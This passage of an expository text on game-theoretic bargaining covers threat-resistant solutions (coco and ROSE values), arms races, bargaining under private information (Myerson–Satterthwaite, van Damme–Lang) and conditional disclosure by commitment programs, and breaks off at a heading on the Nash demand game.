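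The attack example shows how these axioms lead to threats. Suppose party 1 could only attack, and the only alternative to the resulting payoffs were an agreement worth (6, 4). Party 1 would be at least 2 units ahead in every outcome, so it would also have to be at least 2 ahead in the solution, which gives it at least 6 of the 10 units. If party 1 can also leave, it has an additional action, so it must still get at least 6. Party 2 can keep party 1's lead to no more than 2 by attacking, so by the same argument it gets at least 4. Only (6, 4) satisfies both requirements.

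The step that adds the option of leaving is doubtful. Someone who cannot help attacking, perhaps because a machine will do it automatically, can reasonably expect the other party to make concessions to avoid the attack. It is less clear that the other party should concede as much to someone who could simply leave. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If the first driver's car has no steering wheel from the start, the second driver will swerve. If someone then installs a wheel, the second driver has a reason to insist that the first sometimes swerve, so the added option makes the first driver worse off.

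The axiom also makes weapons profitable. If party 1 acquires, at no cost, a way to make party 2 lose 1,000 units, and party 2 has no defence or counter-threat, party 1's coco value rises by 500. Party 1 never has to use the weapon, but the payment grows in proportion to the damage the weapon could do.

Kohlberg and Neyman later extended this approach to more than two parties in *Cooperative strategic games*. Their value reflects each party's ability to threaten the others and agrees with the coco value in two-party games. In *A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (2025), Rachmilevitch extended the decomposition to bargaining problems. He formulates a coco axiom and proves that the Nash solution is the only scale-invariant rule that satisfies it, so the Nash solution is closely connected to the coco value even when the parties cannot transfer utility.

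### Fallbacks that the parties would actually choose

Treutlein also refers to 2022 work on threat-resistant bargaining by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor. One idea is to compute d from an equilibrium of the game without negotiation, so that each party's fallback is its best response to the other's. In the attack example, this makes d equal to (2, 2), and the parties agree on (5, 5).

Many games have several equilibria, and each can lead to a different agreement. In chicken, one driver swerves in one equilibrium and the other driver in another, so choosing an equilibrium already decides most of the dispute. Allowing fallbacks that depend on a shared random signal, such as a coin toss that determines who swerves, makes suitable fallbacks easier to compute but also increases their number. Treutlein shows that with three or more parties, when d is an equilibrium, sometimes every agreement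 that improves on it for everyone leaves some group better off making its own deal. This can happen because two parties who cooperate may harm a third.

A small change in one party's tastes can also have a large effect on the price. Suppose a baker has a loaf that is worthless to him and worth 3 to a customer. He can give it to her, throw it away, or set fire to her house, which would cost her 100. If he would get a penny's worth of pleasure from the fire, he does best to set it when talks fail, and the customer pays him about 51.50. If he would dislike the fire by the same amount, he might throw the loaf away when talks fail, and she pays about 1.50. Bargaining this way gives the parties a reason to cultivate or feign a taste for harming each other.

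A more basic objection to treating attacks as empty threats is that a party can plan in advance what it will do in every contingency, and should choose the plan that leaves it best off. If planning to attack after a breakdown brings party 1 a larger share of an agreement that it expects to reach, then the attack is part of its best plan. Calling the threat not credible assumes that party 1 will reconsider later, which it cannot do if it has bound itself to the plan. The other party can use the same reasoning to justify a plan that ignores all threats. If both parties stick to such plans, they may end up in conflict, like two drivers who both refuse to swerve.

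These arguments could be avoided by defining d as whatever actually happens when bargaining fails. The agreement would then be better for both parties than an actual breakdown. But avoided conflicts leave no record, so the more often the parties' bargaining succeeds, the less evidence they have about d.

### The ROSE value

Diffractor's other main proposal, the ROSE value (random-order surplus extraction), also requires transferable utility. One party is randomly given the initiative. That party commits to an action and pays the other to choose the reply with the largest total payoff. The payment leaves the other party exactly as well off as its own favourite reply would. If the two can increase the total further by also changing the first action, the party without the initiative keeps the increase. The ROSE value is the average of the results when each party has the initiative.

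In the hot-dog example, seller 1 chooses the beach if it has the initiative. Seller 2 would then earn most, 100, by also choosing the beach, but the sellers' combined payoff is larger, at 180, if seller 2 goes to the airport. Seller 1 therefore pays seller 2 enough to bring its payoff up to 100 and keeps 80. The best combined payoff is 240, and seller 2 receives the extra 60, which raises its payoff to 160. If seller 2 has the initiative, it chooses the beach and gets 190, while seller 1 gets 50. The average of the two cases is (65, 175), compared with a coco value of (95, 145).

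The same idea gives a rule for bargaining problems. In the standard example, suppose party 2's fallback is 2, so d is (0, 2). If party 1 had the initiative, it would take 8 and leave 2 for party 2. If party 2 had the initiative, it would take 6 and leave nothing for party 1. The average of these outcomes is (4, 4), which is also the Nash solution. Now suppose party 1 reduces party 2's fallback to 0. The Nash solution moves to (6, 3), but the ROSE outcome stays at (4, 4) because party 1 still could not take more than 8. Under this rule, a party's fallback matters only insofar as it limits what the other can ask for. When the edge of S is curved, several points can qualify, and the parties would have to agree on one.

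The ROSE value does not change if the parties acquire ways to destroy each other's utility that they can add to any action without lowering their own utility. The baker can no longer earn anything from the possibility of arson, but he cannot earn anything from the loaf either. A few requirements imply this when only one party has actions to choose from and the other can only pay.

1. If the baker could only give the loaf away, he could be sure of getting 0. The customer could be sure of getting 3, because she could refuse to pay. With a total of 3, the only possible solution is (0, 3).
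2. Give the baker ways to destroy the customer's utility. Threat resistance requires that the solution remain the same.
3. Let him throw the loaf away as well. For both of them, this is equivalent to giving it to her and then destroying 3 units of her utility, so it adds nothing new.
4. Take away his ways of destroying utility. Losing options cannot help him, and he can still be sure of 0, so he gets 0.

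A baker who can't charge anything for finished bread will not stay in business. If he could make the deal before baking, when a loaf costs him 1, the customer would have to pay 1. That covers his costs, but she still gets the whole gain. Threat resistance has this problem because it does not distinguish between withholding a benefit and threatening harm. It treats the baker's refusal to hand over a loaf he has no use for as a threat, although most people would call it an ordinary part of selling bread.

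The protection against threats is also incomplete, because it covers only damage that occurs whatever the other party does. Suppose party 2 can either earn 8 on its own or do party 1 a favour that gives party 1 4 and leaves party 2 with 5. The favour raises the total from 8 to 9. Under the ROSE value, party 1 pays 3 for it, leaving payoffs of (1, 8). Now suppose party 1 can prepare a sabotage that destroys party 2's earnings unless party 2 does the favour. If party 1 has the initiative, it gets the favour without paying, and the payoffs are (4, 5). If party 2 has the initiative, they remain (1, 8). The average is (2.5, 6.5), so party 1 gains 1.5 from the threat. Making the sabotage ten times as destructive would not increase this gain, whereas under the coco value a costless and unconditional weapon becomes more profitable as it becomes more destructive.

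### Arming before a certain settlement

A threat in Nash's game costs nothing unless the talks fail. Weapons cost something even if nobody uses them. Suppose two sides dispute a prize of 10 units and first spend g₁ and g₂ on arms. If they fight, side 1 wins with probability p = g₁/(g₁ + g₂), and the fighting destroys a fifth of the prize. War is therefore worth 8p to side 1 and 8(1 − p) to side 2, not counting what they have already spent. They settle instead and share the 2 units they save equally, so side 1 ends up with

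8p + 1 − g₁.

One more unit of arms increases p by about g₂/(g₁ + g₂)². Side 1 therefore keeps buying arms until 8g₂/(g₁ + g₂)² = 1. The sides are in the same position, so they spend the same amount g. The condition becomes 8/(4g) = 1, which gives g = 2. Each side receives 5 in the settlement and keeps 3 after paying for its arms.

They never fight, but they spend 4 units on arms, twice what a war would destroy. The settlement still satisfies the Pareto axiom, because they have already spent this money when they negotiate, and S contains only what they can do with the prize. Both would be better off if neither armed, since each would then get 5. But if one side were unarmed, the other could win a war with a tiny arsenal and would receive almost 9 in the settlement, so a treaty against arming would have to be enforceable.

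The prospect of a more destructive war reduces this waste because winning would be worth less. If fighting destroyed half the prize, each side would spend 1.25 on arms and keep 3.75 after a settlement. If the talks fail with probability q, arms spending stays the same, but each side expects 3 − q when war destroys a fifth of the prize and 3.75 − 2.5q when it destroys half. The more destructive war is therefore worse for both sides if q is above 1/2.

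The waste also depends on how the parties divide the gains, though with transferable utility the three main solutions lead to the same spending. Suppose instead that the possible settlements form the quarter disc of radius 10 from the previous section, war is still worth 8p and 8(1 − p), and each unit of arms costs its owner one unit of utility. Equally armed sides settle at (7.07, 7.07) under any efficient and symmetric rule, but the rules differ in how far the settlement moves when one side becomes slightly stronger. The last row of the table is for the equal-loss solution, under which both parties fall short of their highest possible payoffs by the same amount.

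| Solution | Gain in the settlement if p rises by 0.01 | Each side spends | Each side keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 0.080 | 2.00 | 5.07 |
| Nash | 0.056 | 1.39 | 5.68 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.053 | 1.33 | 5.74 |
| Equal loss | 0.035 | 0.87 | 6.20 |

The less the disagreement point affects the settlement, the less the sides spend on arms and the more they keep. Before they arm, both would therefore prefer the equal-loss solution to the other three. But once one side has the larger arsenal, that side would do better under a rule that gives more weight to d. A custom of disregarding threats can save both sides a lot, but it must survive the stronger side's objections.

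### Agreement in the shadow of conflict

In *Endogenous bargaining power*, Esteban and Sákovics give strength a larger role. They object that standard theory uses the parties' power to determine d but ignores it when dividing the gains over d. Suppose two siblings dispute an inheritance of €10. Going to court would waste €7, and the sibling with the much better lawyer would get €2 of the remaining €3, leaving €1 for the other. The Nash solution divides the €7 equally, so they get €5.50 and €4.50. If the lawyers would consume nearly everything, the siblings would get close to €5 each. Esteban and Sákovics find it unappealing that more destructive conflicts bring the Nash solution closer to an equal division, however unequal the parties' power is.

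One approach replaces the single disagreement point d with a disagreement function D, which specifies what each party would get from conflict over any set of outcomes still in dispute. Its main axiom requires that the agreement stay the same if we remove every outcome that gives some party less than conflict would. This would have little effect if d were fixed, but under D, conflict over the smaller set has a different result, so the axiom applies again.

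1. Neither sibling will accept less than court would bring, so they agree that one gets at least 2 and the other at least 1. This leaves 7 in dispute.
2. If court always wastes 70% of what is in dispute and divides the rest two to one, a lawsuit over the 7 would give them 1.4 and 0.7. They now agree on at least 3.4 and 1.7.
3. Repeating this leaves less and less in dispute, and the guaranteed amounts approach 6.67 and 3.33.

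Esteban and Sákovics call the result the agreement in the shadow of conflict. It is efficient and unique if, at every stage, conflict would give at least one party noticeably more than the worst it could still get. The axioms do not include efficiency, symmetry or scale invariance. When the edge of S is straight and conflict payoffs shrink in proportion to the prize, the parties divide the prize in the ratio of their conflict payoffs. With equal exchange rates between their utilities, this is a weighted Nash solution in which conflict determines the bargaining power.

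In one of their models, each side chooses how much effort to put into fighting, and the marginal cost of effort rises. Suppose the prize is worth 1, effort r costs r³/3, and one side wins with probability 2/3 when efforts are equal. In equilibrium both sides make the same effort, and the conflict is worth 0.593 to the stronger side and 0.259 to the weaker. The Nash solution gives the stronger side 0.667, which equals its chance of winning, while the agreement in the shadow of conflict gives it 0.696.

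Their theory needs no umpire, because each party would want to fight the way D describes. In the attack example, both would leave if the talks failed, so threats to attack have no effect. But the theory does require the parties to keep their earlier agreements if later talks fail. In step 2, the siblings sue each other only over the remaining 7, which assumes that their agreement about the first 3 still holds. To support this assumption, Esteban and Sákovics observe that even countries at war often refrain from bombing civilians or using certain weapons. The argument is weaker when a breakdown would put the whole prize back at stake.

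The rule also gives the parties a stronger reason to arm. In the contest over 10 units, war gives the sides p and 1 − p of whatever survives, so the rule gives side 1 the fraction p of the whole prize. Its payoff is 10p − g₁, compared with 8p + 1 − g₁ when the sides split the savings from peace equally. Under the rule, each side spends 2.5 on arms and keeps 2.5, whereas it would keep 3 under the equal split.

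## Private information: why efficient bargaining can include disagreement

In Nash's threat game, each party knows exactly how much the other would lose if bargaining broke down. A party without that knowledge has to guess how much the other will concede, and a wrong guess can lead to a war that both wanted to avoid.

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, and each would win a war half the time. War costs A 0.1. It costs B either 0.1 or 0.5, and only B knows which. War is therefore worth 0.4 to A. It is worth 0.4 to B if B's cost is 0.1, and 0 if B's cost is 0.5. A makes one final offer, and they fight if B refuses.

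- If A offers B 0.4, B accepts whatever its cost, and A keeps 0.6.
- If A offers B nothing, B accepts only if its cost is high (A could add a trifle to make sure). A then gets 1, but it gets 0.4 if B's cost is low.

If h is the probability that B's cost is high, the second offer is worth h + 0.4(1 − h) = 0.4 + 0.6h to A. This exceeds 0.6 when h is above 1/3. If the two costs are equally likely, the second offer is worth 0.7, so A makes it, and A and B fight half the time. Yet both know from the start that each would do better with an equal division than with war, whatever B's cost.

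B cannot solve the problem by saying its cost is low, because it would say the same if its cost were high. Fearon treats this incentive to misrepresent as one of the main rationalist explanations for war.

A more elaborate offer does not help A either. Suppose A lets B choose between a fixed share and a claim of low cost, after which B gets 0.4 with probability r and they fight otherwise. A high-cost B could also make the claim and expect 0.4r, so the fixed share must be at least 0.4r. With equally likely costs, A's payoff is at most

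½(1 − 0.4r) + ½(0.4 + 0.2r) = 0.7 − 0.1r.

Reducing the risk of war makes A worse off. A gains from fighting a low-cost B less often, but this gain is smaller than the extra amount it has to give a high-cost B to stop it from pretending its costs are low.

### Efficiency when parties have secrets

Economists call a party's private information its type. An arrangement is incentive-compatible if each party does best by reporting its type honestly when it expects the others to do the same. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, describes such arrangements as plans for a trustworthy mediator, who hears a confidential report from each party and then recommends an outcome.

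The revelation principle extends this to negotiations in which people bluff. Any equilibrium of any negotiation has the same outcomes as some incentive-compatible plan, because the parties could tell the mediator the truth and let her make the bluffs they would have made themselves. If someone could gain by lying to her, they could also have gained by changing their strategy in the original negotiation, so the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium.

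Whether an arrangement is efficient also depends on when we evaluate it. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, distinguish three stages. Ex ante, neither party knows its type. At the interim stage, each party knows its own type but not the other's. Ex post, both parties know both types. At each stage an analyst can impose the incentive constraints or ignore them, which gives six concepts of efficiency.

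Parties usually know their own types when they start to bargain, so the most relevant concept here is interim incentive efficiency. An arrangement has this property if no other incentive-compatible arrangement is better for at least one type of one party and at least as good for every type of both parties.

A's gamble is inefficient ex post, because every war it causes wastes at least 0.2. But it is interim incentive-efficient, because A gets 0.7 from it and would get less from any other incentive-compatible arrangement that both types of B would accept.

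Before B learns its cost, the gamble is worth 0.7 to A and 0.2 to B. Both would then prefer a binding agreement that always gives A 0.75 and B 0.25. But if B learns that its cost is low, it would rather fight, which is worth 0.4 to it, than accept 0.25. The agreement therefore works only if the parties can bind themselves to it before B learns its cost.

Without private information, parties who bargain efficiently would replace a war with an agreement that both prefer. Here, that replacement would change B's incentives. If A promised to settle for an equal division whenever it would otherwise have fought, a high-cost B would also refuse the first offer. An analyst who calls a bargaining outcome efficient must therefore mean that it is efficient among arrangements that give the parties reason to tell the truth, and some of those arrangements include war.

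### Why worthwhile trades fail

A always has a safe offer in this example, but takes a risk because doing so raises its expected payoff. In some other negotiations, no arrangement can avoid every inefficient breakdown. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, consider a seller with one object and a possible buyer. The seller's disagreement payoff is the object's value to him, c, which only he knows. Only the buyer knows its value to her, v. The two values are independent, and both parties are risk-neutral.

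Suppose the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c are drawn independently, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Ideally, they would trade whenever v is above c, which happens half the time. The average gain would be 1/6, counting cases without trade as zero. They cannot achieve this without outside help, as the following argument shows.

1. If they always trade when v is above c, a seller with value c sells with probability 1 − c.
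2. He could pretend that his value is c + δ, for some small δ. He would then get the same deals as a seller who really has that value, and each sale would be worth δ more to him. To keep him honest, the arrangement must give him an expected gain at least δ(1 − c − δ) above that other seller's.
3. Adding up these differences from c to 1 shows that he must expect to gain at least (1 − c)²/2. The average over all possible sellers is 1/6.
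4. The buyer can understate her value in the same way, so she must also expect an average gain of at least 1/6.
5. Together they need 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6.

An outsider would have to contribute the missing 1/6. Without this subsidy, the buyer and seller do best by trading only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. That happens with probability 9/32, and the average gain from each trade is 1/2, so the expected gain is 9/64, about 84% of the ideal. Worthwhile trade fails with probability 7/32, so 7 of every 16 worthwhile trades do not happen, but the loss in expected gain is modest because these are the least valuable trades.

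A simple procedure studied by Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson achieves this outcome. Both parties write down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In one equilibrium, a seller who values the object at c asks for 2c/3 + 1/4, and a buyer who values it at v bids 2v/3 + 1/12. If c is 0.4 and v is 0.6, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer bids about 0.48, so they do not trade. Each misstates their value to get a better price, and accepts that this sometimes prevents a trade.

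The theorem applies to any distributions of values, uniform or not, as long as the ranges overlap and every value in each range has positive density. It can fail without positive density. For example, if the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 leads to every worthwhile trade. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption that money has the same value to a person whether or not they own the object. They find that efficient trade is possible if private information does not affect the parties' utilities too strongly.

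A fixed price gives nobody a reason to lie, and it can preserve much of the gain from trade. With uniform values and a price of 1/2, the expected gain is 1/8, which is three-quarters of the full gain. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that a fixed price can achieve at least half of the full gain when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

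### Extending Nash's solution

Many arrangements can be incentive-efficient, just as many agreements on the sloping edge of the standard example are Pareto-optimal. In *Analysis of two bargaining problems with incomplete information* (1985), Myerson separates the problem into three tasks: finding the arrangements that are feasible given the parties' incentives, then those that are efficient, and then those that are also equitable.

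Myerson's Nobel lecture illustrates this with a seller who values an object at $0 or $80 and a buyer who values it at $20 or $100. Each party's two values are equally likely. Myerson calls a seller at $0 and a buyer at $100 weak, because they would accept a wider range of prices, and the other two types strong. Trade is worthwhile unless both parties are strong.

The natural plan is for the buyer and seller to trade at the midpoint of their values whenever trade is worthwhile. An honest weak seller would get $10 from a strong buyer and $50 from a weak one, for an expected gain of $30. If he pretended to be strong, he would sell only to a weak buyer, but at $90, for an expected gain of $45. The plan is therefore not incentive-compatible.

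Suppose instead that two weak parties always trade at $50, while a weak and a strong party trade with probability q and the weak one makes a profit of y. For the weak party to be honest,

0.5qy + 25 ≥ 0.5q(100 − y), so q ≤ 25/(50 − y).

The strong party will take part only if y is at most 20.

| Weak party's profit against a strong one | Probability that they trade | Weak type expects | Strong type expects | Worthwhile trade fails |
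|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 5/6 | $33.33 | $0 | 1/12 |
| $10 | 5/8 | $28.13 | $3.13 | 3/16 |
| $0 | 1/2 | $25 | $5 | 1/4 |

All three arrangements are interim incentive-efficient. The first causes the fewest failures and is best ex ante, but it gives a strong party no profit. Myerson's generalisation of the Nash solution selects the third, which causes three times as many failures as the first.

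The third arrangement comes from letting a coin toss decide who makes a final offer. If the seller wins, he asks for $100 whether he is weak or strong, because asking for $20 would earn a weak seller less on average. If the buyer wins, she offers $0. Two weak parties always trade, at an average price of $50. A weak and a strong party trade half the time, always at the price the strong party proposes.

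Myerson (1984), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information*, bases the solution on three axioms. Under one, roughly, tossing a coin for the right to dictate the terms is a solution if each party would have a clearly best arrangement as dictator and the toss is efficient given the incentive constraints. Another extends IIA to these problems. The third makes the solution depend on probabilities and utilities only through their products, since making an outcome twice as likely but half as important doesn't change its effect on a decision. The solutions form the smallest set that satisfies these axioms, so there can be more than one.

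We can apply the first axiom to the war over the prize. If the costs are equally likely, A would make the risky offer after winning the toss. If B won the toss, it would offer A 0.4 and keep 0.6, whatever its cost.

| Arrangement | A | B with low cost | B with high cost | Probability of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A makes the final offer | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| B makes the final offer | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
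| A coin toss decides who offers | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1/4 |
| Equal division | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Nash solution if A knew B's cost | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |

The coin toss is interim incentive-efficient, so it is one of Myerson's solutions. It leads to war a quarter of the time. B gets as much as it would under the Nash solution if A knew B's cost. A gets 0.05 less, which equals the expected waste from war. An equal division would prevent war but reduce A's payoff further.

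Myerson also describes his solutions as arrangements that are equitable and efficient in terms of virtual utilities. A party's virtual utility differs from its real utility when another of its types would be tempted to imitate it. *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility* gives the example of a seller whose goods are either good or bad. A seller with good goods would actually accept any price above $40 per unit, but his virtual reservation price is $50. At $50 he sells only a third of his supply, while a seller with bad goods sells everything at $30. The buyer and the seller with good goods would both gain if he sold more, but a seller with bad goods would then claim that his were good. Leaving two-thirds of the supply unsold makes a claim of good quality credible, just as the risk of war makes a claim of low cost credible.

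John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed an earlier extension in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information* (1972). They modelled the negotiation as a game and used axioms to select one point from the payoffs of its especially stable equilibria and mixtures of those equilibria. Their solution maximises a product of gains with a separate factor for each type of each party, weighted by that type's probability.

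### Why agreements cannot respond to secret fallbacks

In the war example, A is uncertain only about B's disagreement payoff. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (van Damme and Lang, 2024) studies such problems in general. Both parties know what every agreement is worth to each of them and that disagreement is inefficient. Unlike in Myerson and Satterthwaite's model, there are therefore many incentive-compatible ways to avoid disagreement, as long as at least one agreement is better for both parties than disagreement, whatever their types. The parties can choose such an agreement and ignore their private information.

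van Damme and Lang show that, under certain conditions, a fully efficient arrangement has to treat all types alike. Each party must expect the same payoff from it whatever its disagreement payoff. This holds for two parties in any of three cases:

- their disagreement payoffs are statistically independent;
- the efficient edge of S is a straight line, and every combination of types has positive probability;
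- the edge is not straight, every combination has positive probability, and at least one party has no more than two types.

If the parties always agree, B never receives its disagreement payoff. With independent payoffs, that payoff therefore has no effect on which report is best for B. If one report led to a better agreement than another, every type of B would choose it.

Independence matters because a party could otherwise infer something about the other's type from its own. If strong parties usually face weak ones, for example, a weak party might hesitate to claim strength because the other party is probably strong and will claim strength too. The proof for a straight edge shows that this cannot help.

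1. Measure utilities so that every efficient agreement gives the parties a total of 1. If an arrangement is always efficient, choosing what to report is then a game in which one party gains whatever the other loses.
2. Every such game has a value. Party 1 can guarantee itself an expected payoff of at least v, and party 2 can guarantee itself at least 1 − v.
3. Each type of party 1 must therefore expect at least v from being honest, or it would switch to the guaranteed strategy. The same applies to party 2 and 1 − v.
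4. If some type of party 1 expected more than v, party 1's average would exceed v, and party 2's average would be below 1 − v. This contradicts step 3.

The result conflicts with the usual view that a better fallback brings a better agreement. A rule that ignores secret fallbacks still satisfies disagreement point monotonicity, because nobody loses when their fallback improves, but nobody gains either. Van Damme and Lang conclude that the common advice that negotiators should improve their alternatives is incomplete.

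In their introductory example, two people must decide which of them gets an indivisible dollar, and each gets 25 cents if they fail to agree. Suppose one is neutral towards risk and the other's utility for money is its square root. The 25 cents is then worth a quarter as much as the dollar to the first person and half as much to the second. With full information, the Nash solution gives the second, more cautious person the dollar with probability 0.625, because disagreement is the safe outcome here. If their attitudes to risk are private, but both are known to prefer a coin toss to disagreement, any symmetric rule that always produces agreement must give each an even chance of getting the dollar.

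The terms of an agreement can depend on a party's secret fallback only if claiming a good fallback carries a risk. In the war example, suppose that claiming a low cost leads to war with probability w and otherwise gets B the share s. A high-cost B must get at least (1 − w)s for admitting its cost, or it would claim a low cost too, so the two shares can differ by at most ws. The Nash solution with full information would give B 0.5 if its cost is low and 0.3 if it is high. To give B those shares when its cost is secret, A has to fight with probability at least 0.4 after a claim of low cost. A 2% risk of war would allow a difference of only 0.01.

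The egalitarian solution does worst, because the parties would always fight. It requires equal gains over d, so B's payoff must be 0.4 higher when its cost is low than when it is high. To stop a high-cost B from claiming the higher payoff, A would have to fight every time B claimed a low cost. B would then gain nothing from bargaining when its cost is low, and equality would require that nobody gain anything when its cost is high either. Van Damme and Lang prove more generally that, with money payments and independent disagreement payoffs, the parties always disagree, except possibly when both have their lowest disagreement payoff.

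The shape of the efficient edge matters because, if the edge is not straight, a punishment for lying can be efficient ex post. In one of van Damme and Lang's examples, one agreement is worth 0.7 to each party, while two others give 1 to one party and nothing to the other. A strong party almost always faces a weak one. If only one party claims to be strong, it gets 0.75 and the other gets about 0.58. If both claim to be strong, the rule gives everything to one of them in a way neither can predict, so each gets only 0.5 on average and a weak party has no reason to bluff. The parties' payoffs depend on their types, even though the parties never disagree. Similar exceptions can arise with three or more parties, or when some combinations of types are impossible, because contradictory claims then prove that someone lied.

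### Would the parties carry out an inefficient plan?

These arrangements work only if rejecting an offer carries a real risk of conflict. After B rejects A's offer of nothing, A knows that B's cost is low. A would then rather offer 0.4 and keep 0.6 than fight for a payoff of 0.4. But if B expects a second offer, a high-cost B will also reject the first.

van Damme and Lang object to the solutions of Harsanyi and Selten and of Myerson for this reason. These solutions generally allow some inefficient disagreement, and parties who can renegotiate will not carry it out. They also reject the obvious alternative of maximising the parties' total expected utility ex ante, because it does not fairly balance the interests of a party's different types. They conclude that there is still no good general solution for parties with limited powers of commitment.

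Holmstrom and Myerson found that the parties may unanimously reject an incentive-efficient rule, because a proposal to change it can reveal information. They call a rule durable if it can withstand such rejection, and they prove that some rules are both efficient and durable.

Pęski (2024) also considers the general problem of bargaining under incomplete information unsolved, but he obtains a definite prediction in one case. In each round, a randomly selected proposer may offer any procedure for allocating a single good and making payments. If each party has two possible types, each party's ex ante expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium.

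### Contracts that depend on later evidence

If the parties' private information will become verifiable before they carry out the agreement, they can write a contingent contract, whose terms depend on that information, and the incentive constraints disappear.

de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen (2019), in *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information*, describe a laptop manufacturer and a chip supplier who must divide their future profits. Each knows whether its own parts will be old or new, and thinks the other's are equally likely to be either. Both will be able to see all the parts when production starts. The manufacturer is neutral towards risk, while the supplier's utility is the square root of its income. The table gives the supplier's payments under three contracts, in millions of dollars.

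| Components, chip | Total profit | Nash solution in each case | Harsanyi and Selten | Myerson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, old | 12 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Old, new | 12 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
| New, old | 9 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| New, new | 15 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |

The first contract applies the Nash solution separately to each case. Every division is efficient ex post, but the contract is not efficient at the interim stage. A supplier with an old chip would get $4 million or $3 million with equal probability, and would be just as happy with about $3.48 million for certain. Paying that fixed amount instead would save the manufacturer about $18,000 on average. The other two contracts, based on Harsanyi and Selten's solution and Myerson's solution, remove this risk, but only Myerson's also rewards the supplier for having a new chip.

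de Clippel and colleagues then model the negotiation. Each party proposes a contract and decides whether to insist on it or to be open to the other's. Insisting creates a risk of disagreement, and if both insist, disagreement is certain. They study equilibria in which neither insists. As the risk from one party's insistence approaches zero, some of these equilibria approach an efficient contract. If the edges of the feasible sets are smooth and a mild further condition holds, every such efficient limit is one of Myerson's solutions. This supports his solution for parties who do agree, but says less about whether they will, because agreement is part of the definition of these equilibria.

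Contingent contracts are also harder to use when the private information is about disagreement. A contract between A and B could give B 0.5 if its cost of war is low and 0.3 if it is high. But if they keep the peace, nobody observes what a war would have cost, so the contract would need other evidence, such as an inspection of B's forces.

### Conditional disclosure between programs

If B could prove its cost before they bargained, it might do so voluntarily. Suppose they use the Nash solution once A knows the cost. A low-cost B would prove its cost and get 0.5. A would then infer from silence that B's cost was high, so a silent B would get 0.3. Economists call this unraveling, and because of it, being able to prove one's type is often enough to prevent disagreement.

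Di Giovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give an example where unraveling fails. Country 2 could let inspectors from country 1 see that its army is strong, but the inspectors would also learn which of two locations is its weak point. Country 1 could then make a profitable sneak attack, which it would not risk if it had to guess the location. A strong country 2 therefore refuses inspection. If country 1 thinks that country 2 is unlikely to be strong, it makes an offer that is too low for a strong country 2 to accept, and a strong country 2 fights.

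In one proposal, each party acts through a device, such as a computer program, that can condition both its actions and its disclosures on the other party's device.

1. Each party submits a device that specifies a target agreement. In the example, the target could be a division that reflects country 2's strength, together with a promise not to attack the weak point.
2. If the other party has submitted the matching device, each device reveals its owner's type and carries out the target agreement.
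3. Otherwise, the device reveals nothing to the other party and takes the actions that hold that party to the lowest payoff it can be forced to accept.

Country 2 can now prove its strength without making itself vulnerable, because its device reveals the secret only to a device already committed to not exploiting it. This condition also keeps a party that hasn't committed uninformed, which the punishment in step 3 may require.

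Di Giovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any feasible payoffs, including all ex post efficient ones, that give each type at least what it could get while being punished. Françoise Forges had proved a similar theorem for devices that cannot disclose types, but the payoffs also had to be incentive-compatible. Verified disclosure removes that requirement because a party can no longer lie about its type. It also removes van Damme and Lang's obstacle, so A and B could agree on 0.5 for a low-cost B and 0.3 for a high-cost B without any risk of war.

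Besides honest programs, this solution requires that each party can verify the other's type and see how the other's device will act, and that neither can change its device later. An inspector can count tanks, but it is harder to verify how much suffering a government would tolerate in a war. Di Giovanni and Clifton present their result as an upper bound on cooperation and wrote in 2023 that systems at the time lacked these abilities.

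Their basic devices also recognise only an exact match, so they would punish a different device even if it would have behaved the same way. Their other programs avoid this problem by responding to what the opposing program would do. These programs achieve the same outcomes in an approximate equilibrium, where nobody can gain more than a small amount by switching. But the theorem supports inefficient outcomes as well as efficient ones, and many different divisions of the prize. If A and B choose devices with different target agreements, each device will withhold its information and punish the other party.

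## Incompatible demands: failing to agree on which agreement

Bargaining can fail even if neither party has a secret and a court would enforce whatever they signed. Suppose both parties in the standard example know S and d exactly. Party 1 thinks the Nash solution, (6, 3), is the right agreement and refuses to take less than 6. Party 2 thinks the parties should gain equally, as in the egalitarian solution, (4, 4), and refuses to take less than 4. An agreement (x, y) must satisfy x + 2y ≤ 12, but these demands give 6 + 2 × 4 = 14. If neither party gives way, both get 0.

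Each party has proposed an efficient agreement, and each proposal is supported by respectable axioms. Yet both parties get nothing, which is inefficient because both would prefer either proposal or a compromise such as (5, 3.5). The Pareto axiom applies to a single rule that determines both payoffs. Here each party's demand comes from a different rule, and payoffs taken from two different efficient agreements may not be feasible together. If the parties swapped rules, they would demand 4 and 3, which are compatible, but both would again do better with (5, 3.5).

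Roth's theorem does not exclude this failure because the combination of the two parties' rules violates IIA, even though each rule satisfies it. If S shrinks to the set with corners (0, 0), (0, 6), (4, 4) and (8, 0), both rules select (4, 4) and the parties agree, whereas IIA would require them to stay at d.

Julian Stastny and colleagues call such a clash a normative disagreement. But the parties may not be sincere. Of the three main solutions, the Nash solution gives party 1 the most here and the egalitarian solution gives party 2 the most, so each party may have picked the principle that favors it most.

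### The Nash demand game

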